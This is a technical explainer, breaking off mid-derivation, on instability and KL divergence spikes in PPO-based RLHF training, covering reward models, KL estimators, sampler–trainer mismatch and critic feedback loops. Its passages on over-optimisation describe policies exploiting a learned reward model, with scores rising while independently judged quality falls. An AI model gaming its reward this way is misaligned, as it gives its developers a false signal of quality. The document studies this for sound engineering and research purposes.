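# Instability and KL divergence spikes in PPO-based RLHF training

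## What is PPO training with human feedback, and what do its KL and reward curves measure?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their output. People compare responses to the same prompt, and a network called the reward model learns to predict which response they prefer. The language model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more probable. The classic algorithm for this step is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues published in 2017.

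During a PPO run, engineers mainly track the average score and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's behaviour has moved from its starting point. Both normally rise gradually, but occasionally they jump within a few updates, sometimes in just one of several runs that differ only in their random seed.

Much of the published evidence on these jumps comes from small models. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained the 774-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2 to continue book excerpts in a positive or vividly descriptive style and to summarise articles. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt a later OpenAI summarisation project using openly available Pythia models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters.

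### From comparisons to a score

RLHF usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train a pretrained language model to imitate human-written responses. They then keep a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model, called the reference model, for the rest of training.

The reward model typically starts as another copy, with a new output layer that returns a single number. Labellers see a prompt $x$ and two responses, and pick one. If $y_c$ is the response they chose and $y_r$ the one they rejected, training minimises

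$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big),$$

where $r$ is the score and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns a difference between scores into a probability. (Ziegler's labellers chose among four responses, with a matching formula.) Only differences enter the formula, so the zero point of the score is arbitrary and each team fixes its own. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled the score to mean 0 and variance 1 on responses from the reference model, so that a score of 2 lies two standard deviations above what the starting model typically wrote. Huang and colleagues shifted theirs until human-written summaries averaged zero. A reward of 3 in one project therefore has no fixed relation to a reward of 3 in another.

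PPO then runs four networks together: the reward model, the reference model, the policy and the critic (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*). The policy is the language model being trained, which gives each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability. The critic, or value function, predicts at each token how much reward is still to come.

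### The objective

PPO does not maximise the score alone. For a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ the reward is

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability of the response under the policy, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is its probability under the reference model. The KL penalty coefficient $\beta$ controls how strongly the objective penalizes drift from the reference model. The logarithm of the ratio $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, averaged over responses sampled from the policy, is the KL divergence from the policy to the reference model, or reference KL. The objective is thus the expected score minus $\beta$ times the reference KL.

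The reward model learned from comparisons of text written by the reference model or related models, so its scores for very different text are extrapolations. Ziegler and colleagues say that one purpose of the KL penalty is to keep the policy away from such text. They also describe the penalty as an entropy bonus, because its $-\beta\log\pi$ part rewards the policy for keeping its choices spread out. In their style tasks, labellers judged only the style of a continuation, so the penalty was also needed to keep the text coherent and on topic.

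How far should the policy drift, then? The objective has an exact solution, which Lambert, in *Regularization*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, derives:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The best policy multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. Unless all responses score alike, this policy differs from the reference model, so the KL curve should rise during successful training. A smaller $\beta$ moves the best policy further from the reference model. At the $\beta = 0.05$ used by Huang and colleagues, ten nats of drift (the unit is explained below) subtract half a point from the reward, so that drift increases the net reward whenever the score rises by more than half a point.

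### One training iteration

Each iteration begins with a batch of prompts (512 in the summarisation runs of Huang and colleagues). The policy generates a response to each prompt, and the program stores the log-probability of every sampled token. The reward model assigns one score to each prompt and response, which applies only at the last token. The reference model computes its own log-probabilities for the same tokens.

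The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the penalty can also be split into one term per token. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), a post that reproduces OpenAI's 2019 code, works through an example with the prompt "usually" and the three-token response ", he would". The table uses the post's log-probabilities and score, with $\beta$ = 0.15, the starting value it reports for the style tasks.

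| | "," | "he" | "would" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, reference model | −3.3213 | −4.9980 | −3.8690 | −12.1883 |
| Log-probability, policy | −3.6528 | −5.0406 | −3.2339 | −11.9273 |
| Difference (policy − reference) | −0.3315 | −0.0426 | 0.6351 | 0.2610 |
| Penalty term (−0.15 × difference) | +0.050 | +0.006 | −0.095 | −0.039 |
| Score | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Token reward | +0.050 | +0.006 | 0.305 | 0.361 |

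The policy has become less likely than the reference model to write the comma and "he", so the KL term adds a small amount to the reward for those tokens. It has become more likely to write "would", so the KL term reduces the reward for that token. Over the whole response, the KL term subtracts 0.039 from the reward of 0.4.

The post's formula adds $\beta$ times the difference to the score instead of subtracting it. That would make the token rewards −0.050, −0.006 and 0.495, which sum to 0.439, and would reward the policy for drifting. The plus sign is probably a mistake, because Ziegler and colleagues subtract the penalty from the score, and so does Hugging Face's own PPO software, according to its current documentation, *PPO Trainer*.

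Next the program works out which tokens deserve credit. A token's advantage is how much better it turned out than the critic predicted. The usual estimator starts from the surprise at a single token,

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t,$$

where $r_t$ is the token reward, $V_t$ the critic's prediction before token $t$, and $\gamma$ a discount on later rewards, which both OpenAI's 2019 code and Huang and colleagues set to 1. It then adds up the surprises from that token onwards with shrinking weights:

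$$A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

With $\lambda = 0$, the estimate relies entirely on the critic's next prediction, so an inaccurate critic biases it. Setting $\lambda = 1$ removes that bias by using all the rewards that actually followed, but adds the noise in those rewards. Huang and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.95$.

OpenAI's 2019 code initializes the critic's output layer to zero. If the critic still predicted zero throughout the example, the three advantages at $\lambda = 0.95$ would be 0.331, 0.296 and 0.305. The final score contributes to all three and outweighs the differences in penalty between tokens. PPO implementations then usually "whiten" the advantages, subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, so that the policy learns from how each token's advantage compares with the rest of the batch.

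Only now does the policy change. PPO takes several gradient steps on the same batch, and the policy moves away from the version that wrote the responses. The probability ratio tracks that movement:

$$q_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

The numerator is the token's probability under the policy as it now stands, the denominator its probability under the policy that sampled it, and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it. The loss to minimise is

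$$L = -\,\text{mean}_t\; \min\big(q_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(q_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big),$$

where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range by the nearest end of the range. With the common setting $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the range runs from 0.8 to 1.2. Take a token with a positive advantage. Making it more probable lowers the loss until its ratio reaches 1.2; past that point the term is flat and gives no further push. For a token with a negative advantage the push downwards ends at 0.8. If a ratio has moved in the wrong direction, the minimum selects the unclipped term, and the gradient can still bring it back. Clipping takes away the incentive to go further, which is weaker than holding the ratio inside the range.

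The critic is trained at the same time, using the gap between its predicted returns and the actual returns. Both teams took four passes over each batch, with one gradient step per pass, then discarded the batch and sampled a new one. A run of one million responses in batches of 512 has about 1,950 iterations and 7,800 gradient steps, so a jump that lasts a few updates takes up a very small part of the curve.

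### Two KL divergences

Training logs contain two KL divergences that readers often confuse. The reference KL compares the policy with the frozen reference model and measures total drift since the start of training. The update KL compares the policy before and after an update and measures the size of that step. Hugging Face's documentation lists them as `objective/kl` and `policy/approxkl_avg`, with a warning that they are not the same. The 2023 post incorrectly describes OpenAI's automatic adjustment of $\beta$ as a reaction to the KL between the current and previous policies, but the formula of Ziegler and colleagues uses the reference KL.

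In the first iteration, both KLs have the same baseline because the policy that samples the batch is identical to the reference model. The three-token example comes from this iteration, so its log-probability differences also give the probability ratios, which are 0.72, 0.96 and 1.89. Two of the three are outside the clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2, so the clip fraction (the share of tokens whose ratio is outside that range) is two thirds. Real first steps change the policy much less. When Hugging Face engineers ran OpenAI's original code and recorded the first two passes over a batch, the clip fraction was 0.46%, the ratios were between 0.74 and 1.23, and the update KL was 0.00037.

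That last number is an average per token, while the reference KL is a sum over the response. For the 24-token continuations in that task, 0.00037 per token is about 0.009 nats per response. The same code used a reference KL target of 6 nats. A policy can reach that target in many small steps while the update KL stays low and flat. A single large step raises the update KL immediately, but it affects the measured reference KL only at the next iteration, when the changed policy generates new responses. The update KL also doesn't show direction, since a step back towards the reference model can be as large as a step away from it.

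### Reading the curves

KL divergence is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. At a reference KL of 6 nats, a response sampled from the policy is, on geometric average, $e^6$ (about 400) times as probable under the policy as under the reference model. For a 24-token response, that averages 0.25 nats per token, or a factor of about 1.28 per token.

The reference KL is summed over tokens, so it grows with response length. The same quarter of a nat per token would give about 13 nats over the 53-token limit for summaries in Huang and colleagues' experiments, and 250 nats over a 1,000-token response. KL values from different projects are therefore comparable only if the response lengths are also reported, and within a run the curve can rise simply because responses are getting longer. The reference KL is also estimated from sampled tokens, so individual terms can be negative,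 as two of the three in the example are, although the true divergence never is.

The log also records two reward quantities. The score (`objective/scores` in Hugging Face's software) is the reward model's output, and the penalised reward (`objective/rlhf_reward`) is what remains after the KL penalty. PPO maximises the penalised reward, which falls when the penalty rises by more than the score. Hand-written rules can also affect the reward. Ziegler and colleagues gave a fixed reward of −1 to any continuation without a full stop between tokens 16 and 24, so an early rise in reward may partly reflect the policy learning to end its sentences.

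The KL penalty remains the most popular safeguard of its kind in RLHF, and Lambert reports that most implementations still used it in 2026. Practice has moved away from the penalty for models that learn from automatically checkable tasks, such as mathematics, or that act through software tools. In *Lecture 10*, which accompanies the chapter, Lambert notes that the GLM-5 and Kimi K3 recipes omit the penalty, and that attention has turned to drift from the policy that sampled the data. He adds that verifiable rewards are much less prone to exploitation than reward models. The reference KL is still the main curve to monitor when training against a learned reward model.

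A spike is a rise in KL or reward over a few updates that is large compared with the run's earlier course or with other runs with the same settings. Over-optimisation occurs when the reward model's score still rises while quality, judged independently, falls. Two of Huang and colleagues' one-billion-parameter runs ended up over-optimised, with reference KLs of around 50 and 85 nats. At $\beta = 0.05$, the KL penalty reduced their rewards by roughly 2.5 and 4.3 points, but their penalised rewards were still higher than those of the other runs. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, nevertheless preferred these two runs' summaries to human-written ones less than 20% of the time.

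## When is a spike in the logged KL real, and when does it come from the measurement?

Training programs cannot compute the KL divergence between two language models exactly, because the definition sums over every possible response. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about 10¹¹³ possible 24-token continuations. Programs instead estimate the divergence using only the log-probabilities of the tokens the policy sampled. A spike in the logged KL may mean that the policy has changed, but it may also come from a few unusual tokens in the batch or from a program that scores tokens under a different distribution from the one that produced them.

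### Three estimators

For a sampled token, let $u = \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$ be its probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared three ways of turning $u$ into an estimate:

$$k_1 = -\log u, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac12(\log u)^2, \qquad k_3 = u - 1 - \log u.$$

The first, $k_1$, is the log-probability difference from the worked example in the previous section. It is unbiased because its average over the policy's own samples is the KL divergence, but individual values can be positive or negative. $k_2$ is never negative, but its average differs slightly from the KL divergence. $k_3$ adds $u-1$ to $k_1$. This leaves the average unchanged because $u$ averages 1 over the policy's own samples, since $\sum \pi \cdot (\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi) = \sum \pi_{\text{ref}} = 1$. The added term often cancels much of the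 noise in $k_1$, and $k_3$ is never negative because $\log u$ never exceeds $u-1$.

Schulman tested the three estimators on pairs of normal distributions whose true KL is known. The table gives each estimator's bias and the standard deviation of its single-sample estimates, as multiples of the true KL.

| | Bias, true KL 0.005 | Std. dev., true KL 0.005 | Bias, true KL 0.5 | Std. dev., true KL 0.5 |
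|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | 0 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| $k_2$ | 0.002 | 1.42 | 0.25 | 1.73 |
| $k_3$ | 0 | 1.42 | 0 | 1.7 |

When the distributions are close, reducing the standard error to a tenth of the true KL takes 40,000 samples with $k_1$ and about 200 with $k_3$. Schulman concluded that $k_3$ "appears to be a strictly better estimator".

That holds for his two bell curves, where $u$ rarely becomes large. But a language model can give very little probability to a token that the reference model favours. If the policy gives a sampled token only $e^{-7}$ (about 0.0009) of its reference probability, $u$ is about 1,097, $k_1$ is −7, $k_2$ is 24.5 and $k_3$ is about 1,089. In a batch of 512 responses, this one token raises the average reference KL by 2.1 nats with $k_3$ and lowers it by 0.014 nats with $k_1$. In a batch of 64 responses, it would raise the $k_3$ average by 17 nats. A token that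 is $e^7$ times as probable under the policy as under the reference model causes no such jump, because $k_1$ is 7 and $k_3$ is about 6.

Such tokens can occur in a program without any bug. Suppose the reference model gives two tokens a probability of one half each, and the policy has reduced the second token's probability to $e^{-7}$ of that. The true KL is 0.689 nats. The policy samples the second token about once in 2,200 draws. $k_3$ is 1,089 on that draw and 0.19 on all others, which is far too low. Its average is correct, but the rare token contributes 72% of it. The standard deviation of one draw is 23 nats for $k_3$ and 0.16 for $k_1$, so $k_1$, supposedly the noisier estimator, is about 140 times more precise in this case.

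A $k_3$ curve can therefore spike while the policy hardly changes. Computing $k_1$ on the same tokens usually identifies the cause. If $k_1$ stays flat or dips slightly, a handful of tokens caused the spike. If both estimates rise, and both stay high on a fresh batch from the same checkpoint, the policy has probably changed.

For small policy steps, $k_2$ and $k_3$ are clearly better estimators of the update KL than $k_1$. Hugging Face recorded an example from OpenAI's 2019 code. After two passes over the first batch, the log-probabilities of the sampled tokens had risen by 0.0047 on average, with a variance of 0.00072. Half the mean square of those changes is 0.00037, which is exactly the logged update KL, so the code logs $k_2$. The mean probability ratio in the same record is 1.0051, which gives a $k_3$ of 0.00038. By contrast, $k_1$ comes to −0.0047, which is more than ten times as large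 in magnitude and has the wrong sign, since a KL divergence cannot be negative. $k_1$ averages the changes directly, and their standard deviation of 0.027 per token is about 70 times the KL being estimated. The policy had also just trained on these tokens, so they were no longer an independent sample.

Some of this noise is avoidable. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) notes that the simple sampled estimate has high variance and can be negative, and proposes a "Rao–Blackwellized" estimator. At each position, such an estimator averages the log-ratio over all possible next tokens instead of using only the one drawn. In the two-token example, it would return 0.689 every time. It needs the whole next-token distribution from both models, whereas most code keeps only one log-probability per token.

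### Negative KL

The true KL is never negative, but a $k_1$ average slightly below zero early in training is ordinary noise. If the average stays negative over many batches, the tokens probably came from a different distribution than the one the program uses to compute their log-probabilities.

The size of the error follows from a short identity. If the tokens come from some distribution $\mu$, while the program scores them under the policy $\pi$, the average of $k_1$ is

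$$\text{KL}(\mu \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \text{KL}(\mu \,\|\, \pi).$$

With correct sampling, $\mu$ equals $\pi$ and the second term vanishes. Otherwise, the logged KL understates how far the sampled text has drifted from the reference model, and it turns negative when $\mu$ is closer to the reference model than to the policy. Switching to $k_3$ removes the negative values but does not correct the estimate. According to PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, $k_3$ on tokens not sampled from $\pi$ still gives a non-negative divergence, but it no longer estimates the KL in either direction.

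Truncated sampling is a common cause of the gap. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling from the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p. Suppose the reference model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the policy gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The true KL is +0.047. Top-k sampling with k = 2 never draws the third token, the only one that gained probability, so $k_1$ averages −0.114. OpenAI's 2019 code avoids the problem by turning off both kinds of truncation.

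A forced minimum length does more damage. Suppose the policy gives the end token a probability of 0.9 and the reference model gives it 0.5, but the sampler blocks it. The policy leaves 0.1 for all other tokens, while the reference model leaves 0.5. If the models agree on the relative probabilities of those tokens, each one drawn has a fifth of its reference probability under the policy and adds −1.6 nats to the KL estimate. Ten such tokens add −16 nats, which at $\beta = 0.05$ raises the reward by 0.8 points. The policy can increase this bonus by giving the end token even more probability, so the measurement error also affects training. OpenAI's code produces fixed-length responses more safely by allowing the end token and continuing to sample after it.

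Padding can cause the same kind of gap. Programs add dummy tokens to short prompts so that all prompts in a batch have the same length, and must then mask those tokens and renumber the positions of the real ones. If generation and scoring number the positions differently, the model receives two different inputs. According to a comment in Hugging Face's example code, generation collapsed when the program passed its own position numbers to a function that already adjusts them.

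Hugging Face's engineers also suspect the Adam optimiser's early updates of contributing to negative KL.

The sampling temperature $T$ divides the model's raw outputs (logits) before they become probabilities, so values below 1 concentrate sampling on likely tokens. OpenAI's code also divides by $T$ when it computes log-probabilities. When the Hugging Face engineers left this step out in an informal test, the KL rose faster than expected and performance deteriorated, though they published no figures. One possible reason is that the penalty then underestimates the drift. Suppose the reference model gives two tokens equal probability and the policy's logits for them differ by 1. At $T = 0.7$, the true KL is 0.202 nats, but unscaled log-probabilities give 0.187. This 8% error seems too small to explain the whole effect, but leaving out the division also affects the policy's gradient, which then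 adjusts probabilities at temperature 1 for text sampled at 0.7. The faster rise may therefore have been real drift caused by the error in the log-probabilities.

Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network on each pass during training, causes a simpler error. Two passes through identical weights return different log-probabilities, so the probability ratio is not 1 even before the first update. If the difference between the passes has a standard deviation of 0.1 nats per token, $k_2$ gives an update KL of 0.005 for a policy that has not changed, more than ten times the value in OpenAI's run. Ziegler and colleagues left dropout off during policy training, as the Hugging Face engineers did, without giving a reason.

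AlpacaFarm, a framework for simulating RLHF experiments, clamps negative values at zero. This introduces a bias that is proportionally largest when the policy has barely moved. For Schulman's first pair of distributions, clamping every sampled $k_1$ at zero raises the average from 0.005 to 0.042, more than eight times the true value. For the second pair, it raises the average from 0.5 to 0.70. In the three-token example of the previous section, the sum rises from 0.261 to 0.635. The clamped penalty still lowers the reward for tokens the policy has made more probable, but no longer raises it for tokens the policy has made less probable. Clamping also removes the negative values that would have revealed a sampling error.

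### Good estimates with wrong gradients

The programmer also has to choose where to use the KL estimate. PPO for RLHF subtracts it from the reward and treats it as a constant. Many newer programs add it to the loss and differentiate it automatically. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a variant of PPO that has no critic and compares several responses to the same prompt, made this approach popular. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) shows that an accurate KL estimate can give a wrong gradient when it is used in the loss.

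The KL is an average over the policy's own samples, so changing the policy changes both the log-ratio of each response and how often each response occurs. The full gradient is

$$\nabla\,\text{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\;\nabla\log\pi\Big],$$

and all of it comes from the change in frequencies. Automatic differentiation treats the sampled tokens as fixed data and misses that part. For $k_1$ only $\nabla\log\pi$ remains, which averages zero. A $k_1$ penalty in the loss therefore adds noise and does nothing to hold the policy back, whatever the value of $\beta$. In a small simulation by Tang and Munos, training on this loss alone made the KL rise over time, probably because the random steps carried the policy away.

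Differentiating $k_3$ gives $(1-u)\,\nabla\log\pi$. The $\nabla\log\pi$ term again averages to zero, and the remaining term, $-u\,\nabla\log\pi$, averages to the gradient of the reversed divergence, $\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)$. Penalizing this divergence still pulls the policy towards the reference model, but the optimum with a reward is different. The factor $e^{r/\beta}$ in the solution from the previous section becomes $\beta/(\lambda - r)$, with $\lambda$ chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. $k_2$ is the only biased estimator of the three, but it gives the correct gradient for a single token.

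An early token in a response affects which tokens come later. A loss with a separate KL term for each token ignores this effect. Putting $k_1$ in the reward accounts for it, because PPO's advantage for each token includes the penalties on later tokens.

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested the placements by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with checkable answers, using $\beta$ values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.

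| Estimator and placement | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| $k_1$ in the loss | Zero | Unstable in several runs |
| $k_3$ in the reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse at every $\beta$ |
| $k_3$ in the loss | Reversed KL, token by token | Stable |

The Llama model was unstable with $k_1$ in the loss at three of the four values of $\beta$. Shah and colleagues link the collapses with $k_3$ in the reward to the high bias and variance of its gradient. The outlier from earlier in this section is a token that the policy has cut to $e^{-7}$ of its reference probability. At $\beta = 0.05$, this token gets a bonus of 0.35 under $k_1$, which pushes the policy to restore its probability. Under $k_3$ it gets a penalty of 54, which pushes its probability down further, so $u$ grows and the next penalty is larger.

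Of the two stable placements, $k_1$ in the reward performed better than $k_3$ in the loss. At $\beta = 0.05$, it gave the Qwen model average scores that were 6% higher on mathematics tests and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology (both relative). The ranking of the four placements also held in asynchronous training, where the responses come from older versions of the policy. The experiments measure accuracy on verifiable tasks, so they link the placements to collapse rather than to the shape of the KL curve. Classic RLHF with PPO already puts $k_1$ in the reward (the first row of the table). The risk arises when a programmer replaces $k_1$ with the "lower-variance" $k_3$ and leaves it in the reward.

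### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

Since 2025 researchers have studied a discrepancy that remains even when the formulas and settings are right. Large training systems usually generate responses with a sampler built for speed, such as vLLM, and compute gradients with a separate trainer, such as PyTorch's FSDP. Both load the same weights, but they add numbers in different orders and round differently. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems*, found that the resulting token probabilities can differ significantly. In an online write-up, Yao and colleagues report that some tokens had probability 1 in the sampler and 0 in the trainer.

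The sampler and trainer assign nearly the same probability to most tokens, and the damage seems to come from the exceptions. *LongCat-Next* (2026), a technical report on a multimodal model, traces many collapses to a few tokens in a response, or even one. Such a token could have a probability above 0.4 in the sampler and as little as 0.01 in the trainer, while the probabilities of the other tokens in the response differed by about 0.001 on average. If a program took the policy's log-probability from the sampler and the reference model's from the trainer, it would log 3.7 nats of drift on this token alone at the start of training, when the policy and reference model are identical.

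Whether the update KL shows the mismatch depends on where the program gets the old probabilities, the denominators of PPO's ratios. It can take them directly from the sampler or recompute them with the trainer. If it recomputes them, the same software produces both halves of each ratio, so every ratio is exactly 1 before the first gradient step. The ratios then look healthy even though the tokens came from the sampler.

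*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares both options with a control, a sampler called VeXact whose log-probabilities match the trainer's bit for bit. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on mathematics problems.

| Old probabilities | Training reward | Update KL ($k_1$ and $k_3$) |
|---|---|---|
| VeXact (no mismatch) | Stays around 0.93 | Baseline |
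| Recomputed by the trainer | Falls from 0.87 to 0.40 in 650 steps, partly recovers, then falls to nearly 0 after step 1,665 | Nearly flat for the first 700 steps |
| Taken from the vLLM sampler | Falls to about 0.4 | Both rise noticeably |

In the recomputed run, the reward halved while the update KL stayed close to the control's, so the failure was not visible in the log. The run's $k_1$ was even lower than the control's, because positive and negative terms cancelled. The rise in the last row reflects a disagreement between programs as well as any movement of the policy. VeXact also stayed stable with two more random seeds.

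The mismatch also hurt a simpler algorithm. Under REINFORCE, which takes one gradient step per batch and has no clipping, a 30-billion-parameter model with the ordinary sampler began to degrade after step 280, and its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255. The control reached 0.753. Since the two runs differed only in the sampler, this is good evidence that the mismatch causes collapses. A test of single updates suggests that it does so by moving some token probabilities in the wrong direction. A gradient step should raise the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lower it for the others. In the first ten steps on a set of school-level mathematics problems, the probabilities of 17.3% of tokens moved the wrong way with the ordinary sampler, and none did with VeXact.

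The number format accounts for much of the mismatch between training and inference. Most training uses BF16, a 16-bit format that covers a huge range of values with little precision. The next number it can represent after 1 is 1.0078, compared with 1.00098 in FP16, an older format with a smaller range. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu et al., 2025) found that switching to FP16 made the mismatch over whole responses about 24 times smaller. Qi, Liu and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 problems that it could initially solve between 20% and 80% of the time, so a sound algorithm should approach perfect accuracy. With BF16, GRPO peaked at 73% in one software framework and 84% in another before collapsing. Runs in FP16 reached 99%. Keeping BF16 for training but sampling with 32-bit numbers also prevented collapse, though sampling took nearly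 three times as long.

Qi and colleagues call precision the root cause. *Beyond Precision* (2026) disputes this and describes the mismatch as an optimisation failure that is tied to noisy gradients and worsens as the model changes. Its evidence is that lowering the learning rate when responses suddenly grow longer keeps the mismatch down and stabilises training. The two accounts can be reconciled. The VeXact runs show that training stays stable without the rounding differences. But Qi and colleagues also saw the mismatch grow before every collapse while the number format stayed the same, so something in the training was amplifying it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) likewise describe a vicious cycle in *When Speed Kills Stability*.

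Nearly all of these experiments use mathematics problems with automatically checked answers, and none trains PPO with a critic against a learned reward model. The mismatch between sampler and trainer should still occur in that setting, because it exists before any reward enters the calculation and PPO uses the same clipped ratios as GRPO. Its size may differ, since Qi and colleagues found that the mismatch worsens with response length, and their runs allowed 8,000 tokens, compared with 24 to 53 in the early RLHF experiments. Hugging Face's reproduction also generates text with the same library it uses for training, so a mismatch between two programs is an unlikely cause of its spikes. The problem is much more likely in a current RLHF system that writes long answers with a separate sampler.

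With a learned reward, the error can also enter through the KL penalty, but this effect looks minor. With $k_1$ and $\beta = 0.05$, a mismatch of 3.7 nats on one token changes the reward by only 0.18.

Engineers can measure the mismatch by comparing the sampler's and the trainer's log-probabilities for the same tokens before any update. The training library Swift can log the KL between the two without correcting for the mismatch, according to its documentation page *training inference mismatch*. It also reports an effective sample size, which is 1 when the two programs agree on every response and falls as a few responses come to dominate the corrected average. If this KL jumps together with the main curve, the spike may come from the software. If it stays flat, the sampler and trainer agree as well as before, and the spike has another source.

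## How does a policy update that is too large grow into a spike?

If fresh samples confirm the rise in KL and the sampler's probabilities match the trainer's, the policy really has moved. PPO limits this movement with a clipped probability ratio and a KL penalty. When a spike occurs despite both, the usual explanation is a feedback loop in which one oversized update makes the critic's value estimates inaccurate for the new policy, and the next updates then rely on those estimates.

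### The feedback chain

An oversized update changes the responses the policy generates. In the next iteration, the reward model scores the new responses, while the critic still predicts returns from what it learned on the old ones. The critic always lags behind the policy, only slightly after an ordinary update, but after an oversized one it has to predict returns for text unlike anything it was trained on.

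The critic's errors then systematically distort the advantages. Suppose an update raises every response's score by one point, but the critic's predictions stay one point too low at every token. The error cancels at every token except the last, because $V_{t+1}$ and $V_t$ are wrong by the same amount. The last token has no next prediction to cancel its error, so the full point remains. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the last advantage of a 24-token response is 1 point too high and the first is 0.31 too high. Whitening subtracts the average error of 0.59, which leaves the last 0.41 too high and the first 0.28 too low. PPO then makes late tokens more probable and early tokens less probable, regardless of their content.

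Whitening also divides the advantages by their standard deviation, so their overall size is the same whether they carry information or mostly critic error. A misleading batch therefore produces about as large a step as a good one.

The KL penalty gives an overly large update a second way to grow into a spike. When the policy has moved further from the reference model, the penalty on its next batch is larger. The critic has to predict that penalty too, because it is part of the return.

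The closest measurement comes from Hugging Face engineers, who trained on one recorded batch with two versions of the Adam optimiser (the next section explains the difference). After two passes, the more aggressive version had an update KL of 0.0024, about six times that of the version in OpenAI's original code, and a clip fraction of 2.0%, more than four times as high. The average log-probability of the sampled tokens had risen 1.7 times as much, from which the engineers inferred that the KL penalty in the next batch would also be 1.7 times as large. They wrote that "this could get compounded".

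That factor of 1.7 comes from tokens the policy had just trained on, which are a poor guide to what it will write next. In the first iteration the update KL is a better guide, since both KLs start from the same model. Over 24 tokens it comes to 0.057 nats with the aggressive optimiser and 0.009 with the original. At $\beta = 0.15$ these lower the reward by only 0.0085 and 0.0013 points, in a task where scores had a standard deviation of 1. The penalty from one such update is therefore too small to drive the next. Any compounding has to build up over many updates, or work through the scores and the critic.

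| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| An update is several times larger than intended | Hugging Face measured this on the first batch |
| The new responses are unfamiliar to the critic | Follows from the order of steps in PPO; the size of the effect during a spike is unknown |
| Critic errors distort the advantages | Follows from the formula; the size of the effect during a spike is unknown |
| A higher reference KL lowers the next rewards | True by definition; tiny after one update |
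| Distorted rewards and advantages cause another oversized update | Conjecture |

Zheng and colleagues provide indirect evidence for the last link. They trained a 7-billion-parameter dialogue model and found that normalising and clipping the rewards or the advantages made training more stable than plain PPO. Only dividing the rewards by a running standard deviation made no difference, which fits the idea that extreme values cause the instability. But even in a run that clipped normalised rewards at 0.3 standard deviations, the KL kept climbing, and Zheng and colleagues expected the run to collapse eventually. They blame over-optimisation of the reward model. If they are right, the KL can rise without a loop, because the reward model keeps giving higher scores to text further from the starting point.

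To test the critic's role directly, researchers could restart several copies of a run just after an oversized update and, in half of them, retrain the critic on new responses before the policy resumes learning. If only the copies without the retrained critic spiked, that would indicate that the critic's errors help turn an oversized update into a spike.

### Why clipping does not bound the KL

Clipping, which is meant to prevent oversized updates, acts on the gradient and only after the policy has moved. At the first gradient step on a new batch, every ratio is exactly 1, so nothing is clipped and the size of the step depends only on the gradient, the learning rate and the optimiser. With four steps per batch, as in the runs of Ziegler and colleagues, a quarter of all steps have no clipping.

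A clipped token also has no gradient of its own to bring its ratio back into the clipping range. The ratio can move even further out, because other tokens' gradients change the same network weights and an optimiser with momentum keeps applying part of its earlier steps. In Hugging Face's test with the aggressive optimiser, the ratios ranged from 0.40 to 1.81 after two passes, although the clipping range was 0.8 to 1.2.

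Even a ratio that stays inside the range says little about the KL. Suppose a token's probability goes from $p$ to $q$, and treat all other tokens at that position as one. The update KL, taken from the old policy to the new, is

$$p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

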